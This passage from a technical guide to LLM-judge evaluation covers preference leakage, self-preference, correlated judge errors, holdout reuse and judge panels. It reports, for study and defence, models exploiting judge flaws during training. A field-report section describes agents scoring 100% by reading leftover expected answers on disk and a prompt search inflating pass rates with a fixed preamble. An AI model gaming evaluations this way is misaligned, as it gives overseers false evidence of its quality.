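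In tests on maths problems with answer keys, Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which flaws a model would exploit. They measured how often a score ranks an exploited flaw above an unexploited one, for which chance gives 0.5. Accuracy scored 0.379, while multiplying how often the model makes a mistake by how often the judge accepts it scored 0.974. The test put accuracy at a disadvantage, because accuracy gives every flaw in a judge the same rank, and it covered only four judges. But a direct comparison of two of them supported the finding. On hard problems, models exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

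Less accurate verdicts can train a better model if they distinguish more finely between replies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared pass-or-fail verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested, yet produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. Many of the differences were small. Ratings left fewer replies with equal rewards, so GRPO had more to learn from.

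A trial run with the model being tuned is therefore a better test of a training judge than the judge's accuracy, provided that people read some of the replies from late in the run. The trial also has to be long enough, since one of 500 steps would have ended before the jump in Liu and colleagues' runs.

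## Judges related to the model they evaluate

A judge can favour a tuned model even if the developer never trained the model on the judge's scores. Suppose the furniture shop has too few good replies to imitate. It asks a large hosted model to write 5,000 new ones, fine-tunes its assistant on them, and then uses the same hosted model as its evaluation judge. The assistant has picked up the judge's phrasing, layout and tone from those replies. If the judge prefers replies that resemble its own, it will score the assistant higher because of the resemblance.

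Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect. The name comes from data leakage, in which test questions turn up in the training data. Preference leakage can happen when every test question is new, so a search for overlapping text won't find it. The model that writes the training data (the generator) can be related to the judge in three ways:

- The generator and the judge are the same model.
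- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and share much of their design and pretraining data.

### Measuring the leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write replies to the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of replies. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's text. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the tuned models on AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and an early version of Arena-Hard (500 questions).

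On AlpacaEval, the two Mistral models tuned on GPT-4o's and Gemini's replies had these win rates against each other:

| Judge | Model tuned on GPT-4o's replies | Model tuned on Gemini's replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred the model that had learned from it. The leakage score measures how far a model's win rate from its related judge exceeds its average from both judges:

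$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{AA} - \bar W_A}{\bar W_A} + \frac{W_{BB} - \bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right]$$

where $W_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge A gives the model tuned on A's text, and $\bar W_A$ is that model's average from the two judges. The first model averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above that. The second averages 54.05%, and Gemini's figure is 16.9% above it. The mean of the two is 18.4%. When the tuned models are about equally good, the score is close to the number of points by which a win rate changes when the developer switches judges (here 18.3).

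A better model would win more often with both judges, so a difference in quality alone can't produce a high score. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased, because a neutral GPT-4o and a very biased Gemini could give the same figures as two mildly biased judges.

The next table averages the scores over both benchmarks. Li and colleagues added the Claude pairs in a later experiment.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
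|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is common, but two pairs don't show it, and both include Llama. Three annotators also compared the tuned models' answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to their votes, Gemini showed the strongest bias toward its own tuned models and Llama showed the weakest toward its own. Li and colleagues suggest that a generator with a distinctive style gives the tuned model more to copy.

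### What makes leakage worse

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral models tuned on GPT-4o's and Gemini's text. Leakage was weaker when the generator and the judge were only members of the same family:

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
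| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on the judge's text generated the training data for a fresh Mistral model. This produced almost as much leakage as training on the judge's text directly. A team that uses an open-weight model to write its training data could therefore have this problem without knowing it, since few developers disclose whose outputs their models were trained on.

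The figure in the last row may also be low because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models whose noisier verdicts would shrink the score.

The training method seemed to matter a great deal. The leakage score averaged 23.6% after SFT, 5.2% after DPO, and −2.7% when the model was not trained but had four of the generator's replies in its prompt as examples. But the DPO models had first learned from human-written replies, and they wrote both replies in each preference pair themselves, with GPT-4o or Gemini only choosing between them. The comparison is therefore largely between learning from a judge's text and learning from its preferences, and DPO on pairs that the judge's model wrote might leak more. The 5.2% average also doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts is safe, because the score stays at zero if a model learns to fool both judges equally.

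Leakage fell in proportion to the generator's share of the training data. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied that share from 10% to 70%, filling the rest with human-written replies or replies from many other models. They found no share below which the leakage clearly disappeared. Smaller tuned models tended to have higher scores (35.4% for Qwen 2.5 3B, against 27.9% for the 14B version), though the trend wasn't smooth.

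Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing. This suggests that leakage would be more of a problem for the shop with a criterion such as "is polite" than with "asks for a photo".

### What the judge responds to

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify the models that had learned from them, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained to tell which of the three tuned models had written a reply was right 82.4% of the time. The tuned models had evidently acquired distinct styles, and the judges' preferences didn't depend on being able to identify the source.

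To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B rewrite the replies while keeping their content. Neutralising the style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. Part of each reduction is probably because one model rewrote all the replies, which made them more alike.

Warning the judge about the bias did not reduce it. On comparisons with human labels, GPT-4's errors in favour of the side related to it exceeded its errors against that side by 17.8 points without a warning in the prompt and by 18.3 points with one. A correction estimated from similar labelled examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

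### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can also overrate a model that wasn't trained on its text, if the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity from answers to multiple-choice questions, using a version of kappa. It compares how often two models choose the same option, weighted by the probabilities they give to each, with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models are each right half the time on questions with four options. By chance, both are right on 25% of the questions and share a wrong answer on another 8.3%, so they agree on 33.3%. If they agree on 60% instead, their similarity is (0.6 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.4.

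Nine judges then marked free-text answers to 8,707 of the same questions as right or wrong, with no answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

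Even with no favouritism, a judge that lacks an answer key tends to pass the mistakes it would have made itself, as in Zhou's maths experiments. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a judge from another company may be less independent than it looks.

### Separating bias from quality

Judge models tend to prefer their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. This preference is a bias only if the answers don't deserve the higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgment of an answer's quality from the score that the judge gives its own answer.

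Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied self-preference using tasks with answer keys. Qwen 2.5 72B judged pairs of answers to maths problems in which one answer was its own and exactly one was right. When it preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

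The 86% may overstate self-preference, because a judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise anyone's correct answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the knowledge test MMLU, Qwen 2.5 72B gave an average probability of 62% to its own wrong answers and about 43% to other models' wrong answers. Only the difference, about 19 points, can count as self-preference. Across all the paper's experiments, about a tenth of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline set by other models' wrong answers.

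That average is less reassuring for anyone using a strong judge, because larger models generally kept more of the excess. On MMLU, the excess was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the figures for large models are based on only a few dozen questions, because those models made few mistakes.

Comparisons between model families need similar care. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare replies from all four. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's replies 16 points more than it supported the other families' replies, while the Yi judge showed no such gap. This mostly reflects the fact that Qwen wrote the best replies and Yi the worst. The better question is whether a family's replies do better with their own judge than with the other judges:

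| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families gained, by 3 to 8 points, and controlling for human preferences on a subset didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain part of the effect. The judges assigned words in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned words in other text, and adding this to the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, since good writing might also be more predictable to a judge. The judges also changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed.

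*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controls. The judges had seemed to favour their own work, but the raw gap came from differences in quality and from two judges that gave high marks to nearly everything. Taken together, the studies suggest a real bias of several points in many judges, though it is much smaller than the raw figures imply and absent in some judges.

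### When the judge helps to build the system

Developers also put judges inside the systems they build. The shop might use best-of-n to answer its customers, with a judge picking which reply to send. If the same judge then evaluates those replies, it grades its own choices.

The clearest test comes from search engines. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, took systems from a retrieval competition and reordered the documents they had found, using relevance labels from a judge called Umbrela. This consistently improved the systems, as measured by human assessors' labels. When Clarke and Dietz scored the same systems with Umbrela's own labels, twelve scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but those twelve scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

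The judge also became worse at ranking the systems. Its Kendall's tau with the human ranking had been 0.89, meaning about one pair of systems in 18 was in the wrong order. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fell to 0.63 after the reordering, or about one pair in five. Among the top ten systems it was 0.38, or nearly one pair in three. This was an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the labels later used to grade them. A system that used a merely similar judge would probably gain less.

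In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Laura Dietz describes how this could affect a whole field. Researchers test a judge and find that it agrees with people. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The test no longer applies, since it covered systems built without the judge, but the leaderboard shows no sign of the problem. Systems increasingly rank highly for matching the judge's preferences, and their success leads more developers to build the judge into their own systems.

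Dietz doubts that panels or judges from other model families can stop this, because a developer can build those into a system too. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that each round of evaluation needs new human involvement. The human labels have to be new because developers can train on old ones, just as they can on a judge's labels.

### Using one model for both jobs

In the AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain calls using the same model "usually fine", because judging is a different task from answering. His advice is for judges that make one narrow yes-or-no decision, such as whether a reply asks for a photo. The developer checks the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates on held-out labelled examples, and tries another model if either rate is poor. Adding a new provider can take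 considerable work in some organisations, so Husain wouldn't do it without evidence of a problem.

The best evidence that models catch errors in their own document-based answers about as often as other models do comes from *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026). The study changed one fact in the source passages, such as a 48% rise in attendance that became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from the altered passages, and all three then checked every answer against the originals. When an answer repeated the false fact, the model that had written it caught the error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did (95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 more).

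The experiment tests leniency well but shared mistakes poorly. The errors came from the altered passages, so the judge had no reason to treat them as correct. A model that misreads the shop's refund policy when writing a reply may well misread it again when checking the reply.

Narrow criteria also don't remove self-preference entirely. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. The bias was much milder than in pairwise comparisons, and on instructions such as "no commas" it was statistically clear in only two judges. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failed answers, and 97% of its verdicts were correct.

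On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, GPT-5 scored itself almost 5 points too high relative to a panel of judges, while the Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more bias than those about accuracy, and criteria describing faults produced more bias than those describing merits.

Validating a judge only once, or sharing one calibration across models, can miss a bias that favours only one of the models. Suppose the shop's judge passes 30% of bad replies from a related model and 20% from an unrelated one, and passes 90% of good replies from both. If half of each model's replies are good, the related model scores 60% and the unrelated one 55%. Even with 100 bad replies from each model, the 95% interval for the difference in false-positive rates would be about ±12 points, more than the 10-point difference.

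Husain's advice therefore works best when the shop compares two checkpoints trained on the same text, since any favouritism should affect both about equally. It is much riskier when the deployed model was trained on human agents' replies and the new one on replies from the judge's model, because the new model's 55% win rate could then be entirely due to leakage.

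## Keeping the evaluation independent of training

In the simplest version of the furniture shop's loop, one judge with one rubric selects the training data, supplies the reward, picks the checkpoint and approves the release. A mistake in that judge raises the model's score at every stage, and no later stage reveals it. The shop can separate training from evaluation in several ways, each of which exposes different mistakes.

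### What training and evaluation can share

| What the shop separates | Errors this exposes | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Replies and settings that suit only the messages used in training | Any judge error that recurs on new messages |
| Judge prompt | Tricks that depend on the wording of the instructions or on how the software extracts the score | The judge model's own tastes and gaps in knowledge |
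| Judge model | Mistakes that only the training judge makes | Mistakes that both judges make |
| Rubric | Faults that the training rubric leaves out, such as padding | Faults that neither rubric mentions |
| Source of the data | Favouritism towards text from the judge's own model | Errors the judge makes on everyone's text |

Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the false promises of a refund, because the model makes the same promise to new customers and the judge accepts it again. A second judge may accept it too, since neither the message nor the reply shows whether the shop has sent the money. Both judges would need the payment records to check this, so a person who can look up the order is a better check than another judge that can't.

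A random split also doesn't fully separate the training prompts from the test prompts, because customers often write twice about the same table. If one message goes into training and the other into the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorized. The shop should therefore split its messages by customer and take the release prompts from the most recent weeks.

### Assigning prompts, judges and labels

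| | Training | Choosing a checkpoint | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 past messages | The 400 test prompts, reused every round | 400 recent messages, sealed until the decision |
| Judge | A cheap training judge | An evaluation judge from another model family, with its own prompt and a rubric that also penalises faults | The same evaluation judge, as a supplement to people |
| Human labels | 200 random replies from the current model, to measure both judges' errors | 100 random replies from each of the two leading checkpoints | Both models' replies to the same 200 sealed prompts |
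| What developers see | Everything | Scores, and replies when the judges disagree | The result, once |

Each round takes 800 labels, or 40 hours at three minutes per label. Half of the labels go to the release decision, because the evaluation judge has already helped choose the checkpoint by then and is no longer fully independent of it.

### How repeated use wears out a test

A developer who never trains on the test prompts can still fit the model to them. Suppose the developer tries 30 small changes to the data and settings, and keeps each one that raises the score on the same 400 test prompts. Some of those changes raised the score only by chance, and the final model includes all of them.

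Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. About 500 attributes pass this filter by chance. The analyst then built a classifier in which those attributes voted on the label, and it scored over 63% on both sets.

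The size of the illusion follows from the filter. An attribute that passes is on average 1.53 standard errors from zero, which with 10,000 examples means a correlation of 0.0153. The chance that 500 such votes together give the right answer on a held-out example is

$$\Phi\left(0.0153 \times \sqrt{500}\right) = \Phi(0.34) = 63\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Picking the luckiest of 10,000 random classifiers would have given only about 52%. Combining many slightly lucky choices does far more damage than picking one very lucky winner, and a long development project consists mostly of combining choices.

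A held-out judge also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to select checkpoints, and new prompts can't fix this. In the earlier example, picking the best of eight checkpoints gave the winner about 2.8 points of judge bias in its favour. If the shop starts each round from the last winner and the bias carries over, five rounds could add as much as 14 points. Although the shop never trained on that judge's scores, its repeated selections have gradually optimised the model against the judge.

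### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits how much each look at the holdout reveals. Applied to the shop, it works as follows:

1. The shop draws two random samples of messages. Developers may study the open sample freely, and only a program can read the sealed one.
2. The shop sets a threshold (say four points), a noise level and a budget (say ten).
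3. For each checkpoint, the program compares the pass rates on the two samples. It adds a little random noise to the threshold, so that nobody can work out the sealed score by probing it.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the open sample's score. The developer learns only that the score holds up.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the sealed score with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
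6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

If a checkpoint scores 78% on the open sample and 77% on the sealed one, the program reports 78%. If it scores 84% and 77%, the program reports a figure near 77% and uses up one warning, leaving nine. The developer can ask a very large number of questions, because only the warnings use up the sealed sample. On the random data, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four points, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about that much. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

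The shop's samples are small for this method. With 400 messages in each and a pass rate of 78%, the gap would exceed four points by chance about 17% of the time, which would waste the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions over and over and watch a public leaderboard. The rule announces a new score only if it clearly beats the old best:

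1. The organiser fixes a step size, such as three points.
2. The program scores each new entry on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the announced best by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the program repeats the old best.

Suppose the shop's first checkpoint scores 74%, which the program reports as 75%. The next scores 77%, and the program reports 75% again. The third scores 79%, and the program reports 78%. After the first report, the reported score can rise at most eight times, however many checkpoints the shop submits, so developers learn very little about the individual messages in the set.

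In practice nobody knows the right step in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a method that sets the step itself. This test, which they call a heuristic, requires the new entry to beat the old best by one standard error of the paired difference. For the shop's 400 prompts, with 12% of verdicts changing between versions, that is 1.7 points. A checkpoint that is no better than the old best would still pass about 15% of the time.

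They tested the Ladder with an attack that submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, this worthless entry's score climbed steadily with the number of submissions, while under the Ladder it stayed close to its true value. On 1,785 real entries from a contest on the competition site Kaggle, the Ladder and Kaggle's own system produced almost the same ranking, though little overfitting had occurred in that contest. Many developers who check only whether a new version clearly beats the old one are already following something like the Ladder.

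### How well the two methods fit judge scores

The guarantees are very weak at the size of most judge-based test sets. Suppose the shop wants 20 checks to be accurate to within five points, with 95% confidence. If it fixed all 20 checkpoints in advance, the standard bound would require about 1,300 prompts. If each checkpoint may depend on earlier results, the published formulas require about 240,000 prompts for the Ladder, which tracks only the best score, and about 23 million for Thresholdout with a budget of five. These are worst-case figures, and Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Both methods worked in experiments with 4,000 to 10,000 examples.

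Judge scores meet some of the two methods' assumptions. Pass rates and rubric scores have a fixed range, and the prompts are a random sample as long as the shop doesn't add past failures to the sealed set. But a developer who reads the failed replies bypasses the program, since each reply reveals far more than a rounded score. Both methods also assume that the right answers never change, while a hosted judge may change without notice.

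The most serious mismatch is that these methods prevent overfitting to the prompts but not to the judge. They estimate the average verdict the judge would give on all messages of this kind. If the judge accepts every false promise of a refund, that average is too high, and Thresholdout's estimate will be too high as well.

### Adding more judges

The obvious response is to consult several judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different the mistakes are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority of 100 human labels per pair served as ground truth. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

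$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. No number of such judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though finding the best judge requires human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Choosing the best judge from each family didn't help, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies.

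The ground truth may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and some of the shared errors are probably defensible readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose each judge's error on a reply is a shared part $c$ plus a part $u$ of its own. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement between the judges are

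$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

If the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of six points and each judge's own part has one of eight, a single judge is typically off by ten points. Averaging five judges reduces this to 7.0 points, and averaging 100 reduces it to 6.1. The disagreement formula doesn't contain $c$, so judges can agree closely either because they are all right or because they are all wrong in the same way.

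Scores alone cannot show whether the judges share a bias or the replies they favour are really better. If every judge gives ten points too many to replies with a false promise, the scores are the same as if those replies were really ten points better and the judges were accurate. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, and a single reference judge is weak evidence because its own errors look like an error shared by all the other judges. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different families, their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

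Search makes the shared part more harmful. If a developer keeps the reply with the highest average score out of $K$, and the average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

apart from any constant leniency on that prompt. With 16 replies, this is 24 points for one judge in the example and 16 for five. The bound still holds when later replies depend on earlier scores, provided that the errors keep the same average and spread. Reinforcement learning against the panel gives no such assurance, since it moves the model towards whatever the panel overrates.

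Panels still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging the judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly picked better answers than a plain average. But the panel chose a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although 37% of them had at least one correct answer among the 32.

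### A different kind of judge

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, a different type of model might not. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this by comparing two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges on 5,003 rubric judgments that people had also made.

Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On every set of graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

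Part of this may reflect conventions that the human graders followed but the rubric didn't state. On most of the graded sets, nearly all the judges gave lower marks than the human graders did. But this explanation doesn't remove the problem for the shop, because its support staff also follow unwritten conventions.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using a decision model first and passing the cases it was uncertain about to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen using the human labels, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. It did save money, because the language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. A second kind of judge gives the shop a cheap way to detect some errors, since one judge must be wrong when the two disagree, though the shop learns little when they agree.

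### How many labels a judge can replace

Human labels are the main evidence about errors that all the judges share, so the remaining question is how far a judge can reduce the number needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that are good, and $A$ the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. If

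$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth is at most 0.5. The judge's verdicts, however many there are, can make each human label worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, which is then at most two. A judge that matches the truth no more often than the model succeeds can therefore halve the labelling at best.

The theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores, random samples of outputs, and estimates that are right on average whatever the judge's errors. It also assumes that the developer measures the judge's errors separately for each model. Sampling some types of prompt more heavily might do slightly better. If judging is much easier than doing the task, $A$ can exceed $b$ and the limit loosens. With PPI-type corrections, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at most quadruple the value of each label.

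The shop's judge agrees with people on 86% of the best checkpoint's replies. This is higher than the share of those replies that are good, 80%, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. Even so, each human label used with the judge is worth only 1.5 labels used without it. If the model improves to 90% good replies and the judge's error rates stay the same, that figure drops to 1.3. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges with pass-or-fail verdicts made each label worth more than two only when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

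Using such a judge without human labels is riskier. Suppose a judge has the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 20. Two models both get those 80 right, but the first also gets five of the other 20 right, and the second gets 15. The judge marks a model wrong when it corrects one of the judge's mistakes and right when it repeats one, so the first model scores 95 and the second 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

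### Contract and code reviews in production

Wahi's field report shows several of these failures in working systems. The prompt search raised a judged pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by wrapping every explanation in a fixed preamble, with no gain in finding defects.

Wahi's team also overfitted the judge itself. They tuned a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of a small set, described as 15 directories of code. On all 54 directories, the same judge matched 51.9%. If it still matched 80% of those 15, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. Luck could explain much of the drop, since 12 matches out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the rest, so the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model. That figure was also the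 best result from six versions of the judge tested on the same 54 directories.

Some agents under test got high scores by reading the expected answers, which earlier test runs had left on disk. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% after the team removed the files and the agents' file access. The team noticed the problem because the agents passed a case that no honest review would have passed, since an authoring mistake required them to flag a harmless full stop as a serious violation.

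Wahi's team then added five fixed checks:

- Agents under test run without file access, and the team deletes old results first.
- The model that drafts a change to the prompt can't test or apply it, and never sees the held-out cases.
- A program rejects any change that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tells the model to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. Its rejection stands even if a reviewing model approves the change.
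- For sets of at least 20 cases, the team freezes a holdout at the start, and the program reports only its pass rate.
- Each set includes a case that no honest review can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the program and the reviewing model had both accepted a change that lowered the pass rate when the team reran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The team ran no comparison without the checks, so the count doesn't show how much the checks improved the final systems.

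The holdouts were also too small to show much, since most had four to eight cases. In the largest set, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on 81 open cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set typically moved the result by up to one case, so this is weaker evidence of real improvement than Wahi considers it. More importantly, the same judge scored the open and held-out cases, so the preamble that raised the pass rate to 80.0% would probably have raised the holdout score as well. Guarding against this requires a separate measure of defects found, based on human labels.

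### A procedure for each training round

1. Before training, the shop splits its messages, seals the release set and writes down the release rule. It labels 200 random replies from the current model and counts the bad ones that each judge accepts. Suppose that out of 100 bad replies the training judge accepts 30 and the evaluation judge 20. Independent errors would leave six that both accept. If the count is 15, the second judge catches only half of the first one's mistakes.

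2. At each saved checkpoint, both judges grade replies to the 400 test prompts. A person reads 20 of the replies that the training judge scored highest, since new tricks should appear there first.

3. The shop stops training when the evaluation judge's score hasn't beaten its best by a standard error, about 1.7 points, in three checks in a row. Wahi's loop has a similar rule, but it watches the score that the loop is optimising, which may never stop rising when a judge supplies the reward. Rubric dropout can limit the damage from stopping late, and the tuned model's own probabilities offer another stopping signal, but neither reveals a fault that the rubric omits.

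4. Disagreement between the judges, or between the judges and a reader, triggers one of these actions:

| What the shop sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise and the replies read well | Continues training |
| The training judge's score rises and the evaluation judge's stalls for three checks | Stops and keeps the best earlier checkpoint |
| The training judge's score rises and the evaluation judge's falls three points below its best | Pauses and labels replies from before and after the fall |
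| Both scores jump suddenly | Pauses until someone has read 50 replies |
| A reader finds a new kind of bad reply that both judges accept | Stops, corrects the rubric or gives the judges the missing information, and measures their errors again on new labels |

5. When the shop pauses to label, it also samples replies on which the judges agree. Suppose both judges pass 280 of 400 replies, both fail 60, and they disagree on 60. People label all 60 disagreements and find 30 bad replies. They also label 30 of the 280 that both judges passed, and find three bad ones, which suggests about 28 in the whole group. A shop that labelled only the disagreements would miss nearly half of the bad replies that at least one judge had accepted. To estimate overall quality, the shop weights each group by its size.

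6. For the release, the shop opens the sealed set once. Support staff label both models' replies to the same 200 messages, with access to the order records and without knowing which model wrote which reply. The judge's verdicts on all 400 can then narrow the interval through PPI++. If 12% of the human verdicts differ between the models, the 200 labelled pairs alone have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about six points, so a shop that can't tolerate such a drop needs more labels. If the judge prefers the new model and the staff prefer the old one, the old one stays.

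7. After the decision, the sealed messages join the open test prompts, and the shop seals a new set from recent weeks. If the new model failed, the shop doesn't adjust it and try again on the same messages.
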